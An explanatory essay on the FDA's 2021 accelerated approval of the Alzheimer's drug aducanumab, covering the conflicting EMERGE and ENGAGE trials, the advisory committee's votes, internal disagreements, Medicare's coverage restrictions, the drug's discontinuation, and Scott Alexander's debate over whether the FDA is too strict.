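# The FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab as evidence about how reliable expert regulators are

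## The drug, its two trials and the advisers' vote

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that the American company Biogen developed to treat Alzheimer's disease. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. It clears amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for sale on June 7, 2021. Seven months earlier, the agency had asked eleven outside experts to review the evidence, and none accepted the main trial as primary evidence that the drug works. People who argue about how far to trust expert regulators often cite the approval, and its value as evidence depends first on what data the FDA had.

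### Two routes to approval

A company with a new drug runs clinical trials and sends the results to the FDA, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review them. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes two routes from there.

Under traditional approval, a company must show that a drug benefits patients before selling it, generally by measuring how they feel, function or survive. Accelerated approval exists for serious diseases, especially those without a satisfactory treatment. It lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a direct measure of benefit. Tumor shrinkage is a common example, because doctors can see it long before they can tell whether patients live longer. The effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely"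 to predict a benefit, but neither federal law nor the FDA specifies how likely that is. The company must also show in a confirmatory trial that the benefit is real, but it may finish that trial while patients are already taking the drug. Patients therefore get some drugs years sooner, but occasionally a drug turns out not to help them.

Both routes require "substantial evidence," one of a benefit to patients and the other of an effect on the surrogate. *Draft Questions* (2020), which FDA wrote for its outside advisers on aducanumab, says that showing a benefit to patients generally requires two adequate and well-controlled trials. One large trial at many sites can be enough if its evidence is about as strong as two smaller trials would give. Biogen needed that exception, and it also had to account for a second large trial that had failed.

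### Why amyloid

Amyloid was a reasonable target. Beta-amyloid is a short protein fragment that tends to form clumps, which grow into plaques. According to the "amyloid cascade" hypothesis, this clumping starts the disease, and damage from a second protein, tau, follows. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) cites genetic evidence for the hypothesis. The mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's affect either the protein that contains beta-amyloid or the enzyme that cuts it out, and all of them lead to overproduction of beta-amyloid.

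There are also reasons to doubt the focus on amyloid. Tau tracks symptoms and brain shrinkage more closely than plaque does, and some older people have plenty of amyloid and think normally. Earlier drugs also had a dismal record. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington (2022), 244 compounds failed in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2014, including 26 that targeted amyloid.

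Defenders of the hypothesis pointed out that the earlier antibodies had not cleared much plaque, and that some of their trials had enrolled people with no amyloid in their brains. Aducanumab did clear plaque. In an early trial of 165 people, called PRIME or Study 103, a year on the highest dose brought amyloid down almost to the level at which a brain scan counts as negative. The drug was therefore a fairer test of the hypothesis than the earlier antibodies.

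### The trials and the halt

Biogen began two large trials with identical designs in 2015, ENGAGE (Study 301) in late summer and EMERGE (Study 302) a month later. ENGAGE treated 1,647 people and EMERGE 1,638. All were aged 50 to 85 and had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, with amyloid confirmed by a scan. Each trial randomly assigned participants to placebo, a low dose or a high dose for about eighteen months. Neither the patients nor the clinicians who scored them knew which treatment each patient was getting.

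About two-thirds of the participants carried ApoE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling on the drug more likely, and Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 milligrams per kilogram while others worked up to 10. In March 2017, with the trials under way, it raised the carriers' target to 10 as well. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more people than EMERGE by then, so a smaller share of its patients received all fourteen possible infusions at the top dose. The shares were 22 percent in ENGAGE and 29 percent in EMERGE, and much of the later argument depends on that small difference.

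The main measure was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas such as memory, orientation and personal care at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because of a futility analysis, a check during a trial of whether it is still likely to succeed. Statisticians used the data up to December 2018, from roughly the first half of the patients, to estimate each trial's chance of ending with a statistically significant result. The trials counted as futile if that chance was below 20 percent for every dose in both trials. To project the results still to come, the statisticians pooled the two trials, assuming that the drug was having about the same effect in each. But high-dose patients had so far declined 18 percent less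 than placebo patients in EMERGE and 15 percent more in ENGAGE, so the two results offset each other in the pooled projection. Separate projections would have given the high dose a 59 percent chance of success in EMERGE and zero in ENGAGE, and the trials would have continued.

Data had kept coming in, still blinded, between December and the halt. With those added, Biogen announced about six months later that EMERGE had succeeded after all. The final results for the high dose, compared with placebo, were these:

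| | EMERGE (302) | ENGAGE (301) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference on the 18-point scale | 0.39 less decline | 0.03 more decline |
| As a share of the placebo group's decline | 22% less | 2% more |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.69 less to 0.09 less | 0.26 less to 0.33 more |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. The low dose made no statistically significant difference in either trial.

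By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, results this far apart would turn up about one time in twenty if the drug had the same true effect in both trials. Averaging the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points with a p-value near 0.09, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. The average is weak evidence because it was calculated after the fact, but it suggests that if neither trial gets special treatment, the drug has perhaps a small benefit and quite possibly none.

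Even the EMERGE result is small for a patient. As Heidebrink and Paulson note, the 0.39-point difference is less than 0.5, the smallest amount by which one person's score can change. A difference that size would result if about four in five patients ended up half a point better in one of the six areas and the rest no better. The placebo group worsened by 1.74 points over the eighteen months, so the difference equals roughly four months of decline. Experts have not agreed on how large a difference must be to matter, though some have suggested a full point over a year for someone with mild impairment.

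But brain swelling was a common side effect. Scans showed it in about 35 percent of high-dose patients, and in 65 percent of those with two copies of ApoE4. Roughly a quarter of the cases caused symptoms, most often headache, which typically lasted about five weeks. Small bleeds appeared in 19 to 20 percent of the high-dose patients who had swelling and in 6 to 9 percent of those who did not. Serious cases of swelling or bleeding, some involving seizures, affected about 1.5 percent of high-dose patients and 0.2 percent of those on placebo.

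### Two readings of the same data

FDA staff disagreed about how to interpret this. The neuroscience office, under director Billy Dunn, thought EMERGE could support approval, but the agency's statisticians did not. Minutes of an internal FDA council from the spring of 2021, which appear in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), record both arguments.

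The neuroscience staff started with EMERGE, where high-dose patients had done better than placebo patients on the main scale and on all three secondary measures of thinking and daily function. The staff considered it very unlikely that chance would produce all four results. They gave two reasons why ENGAGE had not shown the same benefit. Its high-dose group included a few patients whose disease progressed unusually fast, which worsened the group's average, and fewer of its patients had received the full dose. When the staff matched patients who had more than eight uninterrupted infusions at the top dose with similar placebo patients, the drug seemed to slow decline by comparable amounts in both trials. But in the same analysis, patients with an intermediate number of top-dose infusions fared differently in the two trials, which the dosing explanation does not predict.

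Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, objected to the whole approach. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike except for the drug, so a difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the drug. This reasoning applies to the comparison planned in advance, but not to a post hoc analysis, which analysts choose after seeing the data, and especially not to a comparison of patients selected by how much of the drug they managed to take. Patients who get through nine straight infusions without a pause for brain swelling may differ from other patients in many ways. The planned analyses gave one positive trial and one negative trial, and Massie considered the conflict between them unresolved.

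The statisticians also argued that the dosing explanation didn't fit the trial data. Among EMERGE patients who joined after the 2017 change, the low dose had done better than the high dose. People without ApoE4, who had been on the full high dose from the start, generally responded less than carriers did. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports Massie's alternative explanation, that EMERGE's placebo group might have declined faster by chance after the dose change, making the drug look good by comparison. Biogen replied that its own analysis found this effect to be minimal. The neuroscience staff added that the placebo group had never declined by more than the 2 points the trial's planners had assumed.

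Reviewers also disagreed about whether plaque removal was linked to slower decline, a dispute that mattered later. Within EMERGE, the statisticians found little or no relation between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient fared. The agency's clinical pharmacologists, who sided with the neuroscience office, answered that comparing individual patients can hide a link that is strong across groups, and that dose groups that lost more plaque declined more slowly.

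At the advisers' meeting, Massie said there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial, as Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab* (2021) reports that three of the advisers later argued that EMERGE's p-value of about 0.01 should be above 0.02, because a company that runs two trials and then sets one aside has had two chances at a lucky result. When the FDA had approved other drugs on one main trial, the p-value was typically below 0.01.

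Massie seems to have had the stronger argument by the traditional standard. The dosing explanation may be correct, but it was a guess that fit existing data. A new trial with everyone on the full dose from the start could have tested it.

### A year of joint work

The neuroscience office had worked with Biogen in reaching its view. In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Dunn discussed them with Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, at a neurology conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together through a working group. Massie and other statisticians attended the group's first session on July 2, and a small leadership team that included Massie planned to meet twice a week.

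The same House committees' staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two sides over the following year. The total is unknown because the FDA kept no complete record. In September 2019 the statistical reviewer told colleagues that the data were not substantial evidence. The statisticians raised concerns about the analyses, and from around October the group stopped inviting them to meetings. Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

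The FDA encourages frequent contact with companies in hard cases, and such contact is not improper in itself. After the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained of "unprecedented close collaboration," the FDA began an internal review, which found that the contacts "exceeded the norm in some respects" but were appropriate given how badly patients needed a treatment. The more serious problem is that people who spend a year helping to build an explanation are poorly placed to judge it, and the colleagues best able to challenge this one were no longer involved.

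The FDA and Biogen also worked together on the briefing papers for the outside advisers. Normally the company and the FDA write separate documents so that advisers can compare them, but for aducanumab they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office settled on an agency position first. This time the agency had no settled position. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments, and on October 9, 2020 FDA staff asked the company to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's section. The statistics division learned of the document when a draft arrived two or three days before comments were due. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*, the document's position was that EMERGE remained persuasive despite ENGAGE, with the statistical reviewers dissenting. The internal review later concluded that a joint document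 "was not an appropriate approach in this instance."

### Four votes on November 6, 2020

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts whom the FDA consults on difficult applications. The FDA chooses the questions and usually follows the committee's advice, though it doesn't have to. The committee on nervous system drugs had eleven voting members that day, who could answer yes, no or uncertain to each of four questions. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) gives the vote counts.

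| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301," provide strong evidence that the drug is effective? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, the early trial, provide supportive evidence that the drug is effective? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen shown "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology"? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
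| Given the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the effect on the disease's biology, is it "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness"? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first and last votes are easy to confuse, but they were on different questions. The first, eight to one against, was on EMERGE alone. Several members disliked being asked to ignore ENGAGE, and Michael Gold, the panel's non-voting industry representative, had "real serious issues" with separating two trials of the same design. The last vote, ten to none against, was the main one. Members could consider everything the FDA and Biogen had offered to explain ENGAGE away, and the one member who had supported EMERGE in the first vote no longer did.

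The third vote, on whether there was strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect, was the most favorable to the drug. A pharmacodynamic effect is a change that a drug makes in the body, here in the biology of the disease: amyloid, tau and signs of damage to nerve cells. Five of the eleven advisers voted yes and none voted no, but the other six would not say that the evidence was strong, although the advisers accepted in discussion that amyloid had clearly fallen.

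If anything, the slanted briefing seems to have backfired. Oakes reports that members complained they could not tell the FDA's view from the company's, and at least three thanked Massie by name. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided." Biogen continued to hold that ENGAGE did not "meaningfully detract" from EMERGE.

The advisers never voted on accelerated approval. The FDA did not ask them whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, which is the test for that kind of approval. Dunn told the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy," according to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease*. In a letter to the committee's chair on the day of the approval, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), Dunn acknowledged that the members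 had "not directly discussed" accelerated approval and explained that the FDA had granted it because the drug reduces amyloid plaque.

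## The approval, the resignations and Medicare's refusal to pay for general use

For nine months after Biogen applied, the FDA considered aducanumab for traditional approval. It switched to the accelerated pathway in April 2021, within three weeks of an internal meeting that had gone badly, and approved the drug on June 7. No new trial results for aducanumab had come out in the meantime.

### Three weeks in April

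Internal papers that the House committees published show that accelerated approval was among five possible outcomes FDA officials laid out for Biogen in June 2019. The drug might be ineffective. EMERGE might justify traditional approval, either with some support from ENGAGE or if ENGAGE could be understood well enough to dismiss. The FDA might grant accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid. Or Biogen might have to run another trial. By October 2019 the FDA had told the company that traditional approval looked like the right path, and it kept to that plan even after the outside advisers voted against the evidence in November 2020.

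On March 31 and April 7, 2021, the review team took the case to the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior officials who advise the FDA's drug center on hard decisions. Most members concluded that the evidence did not meet the standard for traditional approval, and most wanted a third trial. One member thought Biogen had met the standard. Another argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly refusing it, because millions of people might take a drug that did nothing for them or harmed them. One senior leader suggested accelerated approval, which had worked well for cancer drugs, arguing that patients with an irreversible disease would accept some uncertainty. The council did not take this up, because nobody had put that option before it.

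The drug center's managers did take it up. On April 26 its director, Patrizia Cavazzoni, held a briefing to decide the matter, and on April 28 officials told Biogen that they were considering accelerated approval. By then FDA staff held three positions:

| Position | Who held it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional approval | Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer; the clinical pharmacology reviewers | EMERGE was persuasive and the early trial supported it |
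| Accelerated approval | The neuroscience office and its parent, the Office of New Drugs; Cavazzoni; the directors of clinical pharmacology and medical policy; the heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centers | The benefit to patients was uncertain, but the drug cleared amyloid, which was reasonably likely to help |
| No approval | Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer; the director of the Office of Biostatistics | The two large trials conflicted, and later analyses could not resolve the conflict |

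Krudys was also willing to accept accelerated approval, and the director of clinical pharmacology backed it, although reviewers in that office had recommended traditional approval. Only the statisticians objected at the briefing. But the agency was less united than this suggests, since most of the council had asked for another trial less than three weeks earlier.

### A label for every patient

The FDA approved aducanumab "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease" at any stage, although the trials had enrolled only people with early disease. According to the House committees' staff report, the agency had suggested such a broad label in June 2020, and in May 2021 it changed Biogen's draft, which described a drug "to delay clinical decline," to the wording it later approved.

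FDA officials told the committees that they chose the broad label because they saw no reason to think the antibody would bind to amyloid only in early disease, and because they did not want patients to fall outside the label as they got worse. Neither reason is evidence that the drug helps people with advanced disease or is safe for them. Biogen staff had worried about this lack of evidence and about the company's credibility, but minutes from July 2020 record "NO plan to push back." A month after the approval, with doctors confused and critics angry, Biogen asked for a change. Under the revised label, doctors were to start treatment only at the stages of disease that the trials had covered.

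The approval also required a confirmatory trial. Biogen had until August 2029 to finish it and until February 2030 to report.

### The FDA's defense

Five weeks later, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) gave the agency's fullest public defense in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They agreed with the outside advisers that the clinical data "were not adequate on their own" to show convincingly that the drug slowed decline. But they considered the data strongly suggestive and argued that Congress had created accelerated approval for exactly this kind of case. The law requires an expected advantage over existing treatments and a reasonable likelihood, rather than certainty, of benefit.

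They argued for acting early because brain function lost during another long trial would not come back. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, the FDA had approved no new kind of drug for it since 2003, and the older drugs treated only symptoms. Many patients and relatives had told the agency that they would accept some doubt about the benefit in return for earlier access. The decision was also reversible, at least in principle. Cavazzoni noted in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, on the day of approval, that the agency could move to take the drug off the market if the confirmatory trial failed.

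In a letter to the committee's chair, Dunn gave the advisers some of the credit for the switch, writing that their discussion of the conflicting trials had contributed to the agency's second look at accelerated approval. Dunn also wrote that patients, families and doctors would make the final decision about using the drug.

All of this depended on whether clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help. In the memorandum that recorded the decision, Dunn (2021) gave six reasons to think so:

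- Plaques are a defining feature of the disease, and its inherited forms reinforce the case for amyloid's role.
- Across the three aducanumab trials, groups that lost more plaque generally declined less.
- The clinical results of EMERGE and the early trial, in which the drug had lowered amyloid, pointed to a benefit.
- In six other antibody programs, larger reductions in plaque went with slower decline, and antibodies that barely touched plaque failed.
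- Aducanumab also lowered markers of tau and of damage to nerve cells.
- When EMERGE patients later enrolled in a follow-up study, those whose scans had fallen below the usual cutoff for amyloid had held steadier than the rest.

Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Dunn acknowledged one exception to the link across groups: patients in the high-dose group in ENGAGE lost plaque but did no better than patients on placebo. The conflict between the two large trials therefore still affected the new argument, which relied on amyloid instead of symptoms.

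Dunn discounted the weak link that Massie had found within individual patients because the trials had randomly assigned patients to doses, not to amounts of plaque loss, so other differences between patients could distort the comparison. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the follow-up finding, which compared patients whose scans cleared with patients whose scans did not.

The evidence from other antibodies was the best of the six, because it came from separate trials and did not depend on explaining ENGAGE's results. But it was still unusual. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* noted that the reviewers had relied on two unapproved drugs, Eli Lilly's donanemab and the antibody now called lecanemab, from Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai. When the FDA released its review documents, BioCentury's *FDA’s rationale for amyloid surrogate endpoint sure to spark controversy*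 (2021) criticized "logic jumps" in the case for amyloid.

### Was amyloid an afterthought?

Critics objected most to the order of events. The FDA had first asked whether aducanumab helped patients, found the evidence insufficient, and then approved it on a different measure. Dunn acknowledged in his memorandum that companies often ask for accelerated approval when a trial disappoints, and that using it to "rescue, or salvage, a failed study" is typically inappropriate. He argued that aducanumab was different because, in the usual case, scientists do not understand the substitute measure well, the drug's effect on it is doubtful, and there is no sign of a clinical benefit.

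The FDA's earlier statements count against it. In its 2018 guidance to companies, it said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on measures such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In 2021 it used the same legal phrase, "reasonably likely to predict", to reach the opposite conclusion, and the guidance was still in place when it approved the drug. Dunn had also told the advisers in November 2020 that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate.

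Since then, however, Lilly had announced in January 2021 that donanemab slowed decline in a mid-sized trial, and it published the results in March. Commentary on Alzforum argued that these data, together with those from aducanumab and lecanemab, were enough for amyloid to meet the "reasonably likely" standard, which would explain why the FDA had not raised the idea with its advisers.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. The donanemab paper was already out when the internal council first met on March 31, and the clinical pharmacologists showed the council data from similar drugs. Yet the review team was still asking about traditional approval. If the new data had changed the team's mind about the surrogate, that meeting was the obvious time to say so. More likely, the council's reaction prompted the switch, and the donanemab results made it easier to defend.

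Plaque could still be a good measure even though the FDA adopted it late. The usual risk of choosing a measure after seeing the data is picking out a lucky result, and luck does not explain the fall in plaque, which was large and appeared in every trial. The weak point was the FDA's judgment that removing plaque would help patients. The agency reached that judgment quickly, on the recommendation of an office that had favored the drug since 2019, and did not ask its outside advisers, although it had almost six weeks between notifying Biogen and approving the drug.

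Later trials supported the FDA's view of amyloid more than many critics expected. In September 2022 Biogen and Eisai announced that lecanemab had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later Roche's antibody gantenerumab failed in two trials. Clearing amyloid with the right antibody probably helps somewhat, but these results do not settle whether aducanumab helps, and the FDA did not have them in June 2021.

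### The resignations

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within days of the approval. Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that the FDA had approved the drug without further discussion with the committee. David Knopman, a neurologist at the Mayo Clinic, had recused himself from the November vote because he had been an investigator in the aducanumab trials. He thought the approval had made a mockery of the committee's role. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" in a letter to the FDA's acting commissioner. He objected to the FDA's late switch to accelerated approval and to the premise that lowering amyloid would help patients.

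The complaint about consultation is valid whatever one thinks of amyloid. The FDA had no duty to consult its advisers again, but it approved the drug on a different argument from the one it had asked them to judge.

### The internal review

On May 30, eight days before the approval, the FDA finished an internal review that cleared its joint work with Biogen but faulted their joint briefing document. The review covered the run-up to the advisers' meeting and did not examine the later switch to accelerated approval. It was not independent, because it was carried out by the Office of Medical Policy, whose director had supported accelerated approval at the April briefing.

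It is still a useful record of how the disagreement inside the agency went unresolved. FDA policy requires staff to take a serious dispute between disciplines up the management chain, as far as the center's director if necessary. Massie had voiced doubts to fellow statisticians in September 2019, but the neuroscience office told the review that it had not grasped the extent of the disagreement until a year later, about ten days before the briefing papers were due. By then, settling the dispute would have meant delaying the advisers' meeting and probably missing the agency's December target for a decision. So the agency sent the dispute to the advisers unsettled, with the statisticians' full review in an appendix that began on page 246.

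The review recommended that the FDA brief senior managers earlier, keep better records of contacts with companies, and use joint briefing documents only when its staff agree about the data. In August 2022 the agency told the House committees that it was still making these changes.

### The price

Biogen set a list price of $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. Its consultants had advised in 2020 that prices above $40,000 would bring in the most revenue, while $15,000 to $20,000 would reach the most patients. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that compares drug prices with their benefits, put a fair price at $3,000 to $8,400.

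Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, would have paid most of the cost. Biogen expected more than 85 percent of its target patients to have Medicare coverage. According to an estimate presented to its board in November 2020, treating 250,000 people could cost the program $12 billion a year. Medicare Part B, which covers drugs infused in a clinic, spent $33.3 billion on all drugs in 2018, so one drug of doubtful benefit could have raised that spending by more than a third.

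Medicare's members paid higher premiums because of aducanumab before many patients had received it. In November 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, raised the monthly Part B premium for 2022 by $21.60, or 14.5 percent. It attributed about half of the increase to reserves in case spending on the drug rose sharply. That half came to roughly $130 a year for each member who paid the standard premium. The premium fell by $5.20 a month in 2023, partly because CMS had lowered its forecast of spending on the drug.

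Spending on the drug stayed low because many of the institutions that would have given it or paid for it refused to. The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, two large hospital systems, announced in July 2021 that they would not administer it. The Department of Veterans Affairs left it off its list of covered drugs in August, and private insurers were also reluctant to cover it. Biogen cut the annual price to $28,200, effective January 2022, and its chief executive admitted that the original price had been "wrong." The company had projected more than $1 billion in US sales for 2021 but sold $3 million worth, enough to treat about 54 people for a year at the original list price.

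### Why Medicare could disagree

According to its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet* (2021), CMS opened a formal review of the drug and others like it on July 12, 2021. It proposed tight limits on coverage in January 2022 and finalized them on April 7.

The two agencies were answering different legal questions. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, and a promising surrogate was enough for accelerated approval. Medicare decides whether to pay, and the Social Security Act limits payment to care that is "reasonable and necessary." CMS therefore looked for improvement in health outcomes, meaning thinking and daily function. It found in its proposal that no trial of an anti-amyloid antibody had "confidently demonstrated a clinically meaningful improvement" in these outcomes, according to a summary by AMCP (2022), an association of managed-care pharmacists. CMS (2022)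 gave the same reason for the final decision.

CMS could refuse to pay for general use without rejecting the FDA's reading of the trials, because Dunn and colleagues had already conceded that the clinical data did not convincingly show a benefit. A drug can meet the test for accelerated approval and still fail Medicare's test, and the difference between the two tests is greatest when the surrogate is new and the clinical results conflict.

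Under CMS's final policy, *Medicare Coverage Policy for Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid* (2022), Medicare would pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved clinical trials. The policy applied to the whole class of drugs, but its terms depended on the type of FDA approval. If an antibody won traditional approval, Medicare could also pay for patients in less demanding studies, such as a large registry that tracks people in ordinary care. Aducanumab remained legal, but the policy withheld most public money from it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had proposed separating approval from insurance coverage more generally in August 2021.

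Patient groups were angry. The Alliance for Aging Research's *CMS Coverage Determination Harms Patients, Sets Troublesome Precedent* (2022) argued that people who had paid into Medicare all their working lives deserved better, and that the antibodies were the first drugs to show promise of slowing Alzheimer's. The objection is fairly weak for aducanumab, given its trial results, but stronger for the other antibodies, because a better drug with accelerated approval would have faced the same restriction until the FDA granted it traditional approval.

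### The end of sales

Biogen withdrew its European application two weeks after Medicare's decision, and in May 2022 it began to dismantle the drug's sales operation. On January 31, 2024 it announced that it would give up aducanumab and stop ENVISION, the confirmatory trial. BrightFocus' *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued* gave the last dates for treatment as May 1, 2024 for people in the trial and November 1 for those with prescriptions.

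Biogen said that concerns about safety or efficacy played no part in the decision. Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm* reported that the company wanted to free up resources for lecanemab, which it was by then selling with Eisai, and for newer drugs. Biogen had also spent a year looking for a partner or outside funding and found neither. It had weighed the time and cost of finishing ENVISION against the advances likely in the field before aducanumab could win traditional approval.

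These commercial reasons are believable, but they left the FDA's condition for approval unmet. In 2021 the agency approved the drug despite doubt about its benefit, on the condition that a further trial would resolve that doubt, and Biogen ended the trial before it had done so.

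## How much one bad approval says about the FDA

Critics took aducanumab as a sign that the FDA had become too willing to approve drugs. An article in *The Atlantic* argued that the agency's standards were slipping. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in August 2021 with *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that the drug probably does not work, but argued that the FDA is still much too strict.

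### The case for a faster FDA

*The Atlantic* traced the decline to the AIDS drugs that the FDA rushed through in the late 1980s and 1990s. Alexander replied that those drugs worked, and that releasing them even a few years sooner probably prevented a hundred thousand deaths. COVID vaccines, which Americans were taking under a provisional authorization, had probably prevented a few hundred thousand more. Most fast-tracked drugs don't save nearly as many lives, but Alexander argued that if a few do, an occasional useless drug is worth accepting.

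The essay then describes the harm done by FDA delays. By Alexander's account, American laboratories had working COVID tests in early 2020 that the FDA would not let them use, while the kit it did allow contained a defective part. By March 1 the United States had run 459 tests and South Korea had run 65,000. The FDA was also slow with vaccines, and had still not fully approved one when Alexander wrote. Another example was an intravenous fluid for infants who cannot absorb food. The approved version damaged their livers, and Alexander wrote that the FDA had kept a safer one, made with fish oil, from most of them for twenty years. Alexander thought the largest loss was the treatments that companies never develop because approval costs about a billion dollars, though nobody can count them.

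The FDA can be strict and still approve a drug like aducanumab if its judgment is poor. Alexander compared it to police who ignore a credible death threat and then send a SWAT team after a marijuana grower. Such a force is bad at its job, and making it stricter or more lenient across the board would fix only one of these mistakes. Similarly, changing a regulator's approval threshold reduces either false approvals or false refusals but increases the other, while better judgment can reduce both. Alexander would still make the FDA's threshold as lenient as possible, and admitted that more drugs like aducanumab would get through.

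He did not blame the staff, whom he considered smart people carrying out a bad mandate. The public is furious when a harmful or useless drug reaches the market and hardly notices the patients who die waiting for a good one, so officials learn to be cautious. Aducanumab fits this account poorly, because patients and their families were pressing for the drug and officials could expect anger if they refused it.

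Alexander's remedy was to split up what FDA approval does. As he understood the law, approval both allowed doctors to prescribe a drug and obliged insurers to pay for it, and it also staked the agency's reputation on the product. He suggested grades instead:

| Stars | What the evidence shows | What the grade might permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No gross danger so far | |
| 2 | Almost certainly safe, effectiveness unknown | Top specialists may prescribe |
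| 3 | Weak, disputed evidence of benefit (aducanumab) | Any doctor may prescribe |
| 4 | Scientific consensus that it works (COVID vaccines in 2021) | The company may advertise |
| 5 | Near certainty | Insurers must pay |

### What the replies changed

The infant nutrition story was the weakest part of the essay. Kevin Drum, another blogger, checked it against a speech by Kathleen Gura, who had spent years getting the fish-oil fluid to patients. He drew a timeline from the speech in Jabberwocking's *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*. The obstacles in that timeline were funders, journals, skeptical doctors and the Swedish manufacturer, which did not apply for approval until 2012. The FDA gave emergency permission in 2002, later suggested a regular research permit, and steered the manufacturer toward a more useful application. It approved the fluid in 2018.

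Alexander conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* that the delay was more like five to ten years than twenty, and that the "loophole" one Boston hospital had used was an ordinary research permit. But he maintained that even when officials follow their rules well and are helpful, babies can still wait for years because the rules require approval first. That is a fair argument about the rules, but it falls far short of supporting the original essay's claim that the FDA does something this destructive every hour of every day. Alexander had also picked up the story from blogs hostile to the FDA, where it was circulating because it was outrageous, so it has the same defect as aducanumab as evidence of the agency's usual conduct.

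Another of Alexander's premises was that Medicare had to cover whatever the FDA approved, and one reader put the possible cost of aducanumab at over $100 billion a year. In a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bet that somebody would stop the spending long before it got that high. Medicare did so the next April by limiting coverage. So existing law already allowed the separation he wanted between approval and payment, at least for a drug with such doubtful benefit.

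The same post discussed a willyreads blogger's objection that surrogate endpoints often mislead, that paying for them gives companies the wrong incentives, and that the trials meant to confirm the benefit often never happen. Alexander was torn about surrogates in general but agreed about aducanumab, because its trials had also measured the real outcome, which did not match the surrogate. Unfinished trials are a serious problem for graded approvals as well, since a low grade is useful only if somebody later finds out whether the drug deserves a higher one. In 2022 HHS OIG found that more than a third of the accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed the planned completion date. Over four years, Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on the drugs whose trials were overdue.

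### A study of the right threshold

Alexander relied on *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) for evidence that the FDA is too strict overall. The paper calculates how much risk of a false approval a regulator should accept for each disease, but he introduced it as one of a series of studies of how many lives earlier approval of past drugs would have saved.

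Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version. They assume a drug has an even chance of working and choose the trial size and pass mark that minimize the expected harm to patients. Leaving out the harm that arises during the trial itself, the quantity for each patient is:

½ × 0.07 × P(approve, if useless) + ½ × severity × P(refuse, if effective)

The 0.07 is their estimate of the harm from a treatment's side effects, on a scale where 1 is death. Severity uses the same scale and combines a disease's deaths and disability. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The best figure depends heavily on the disease:

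| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

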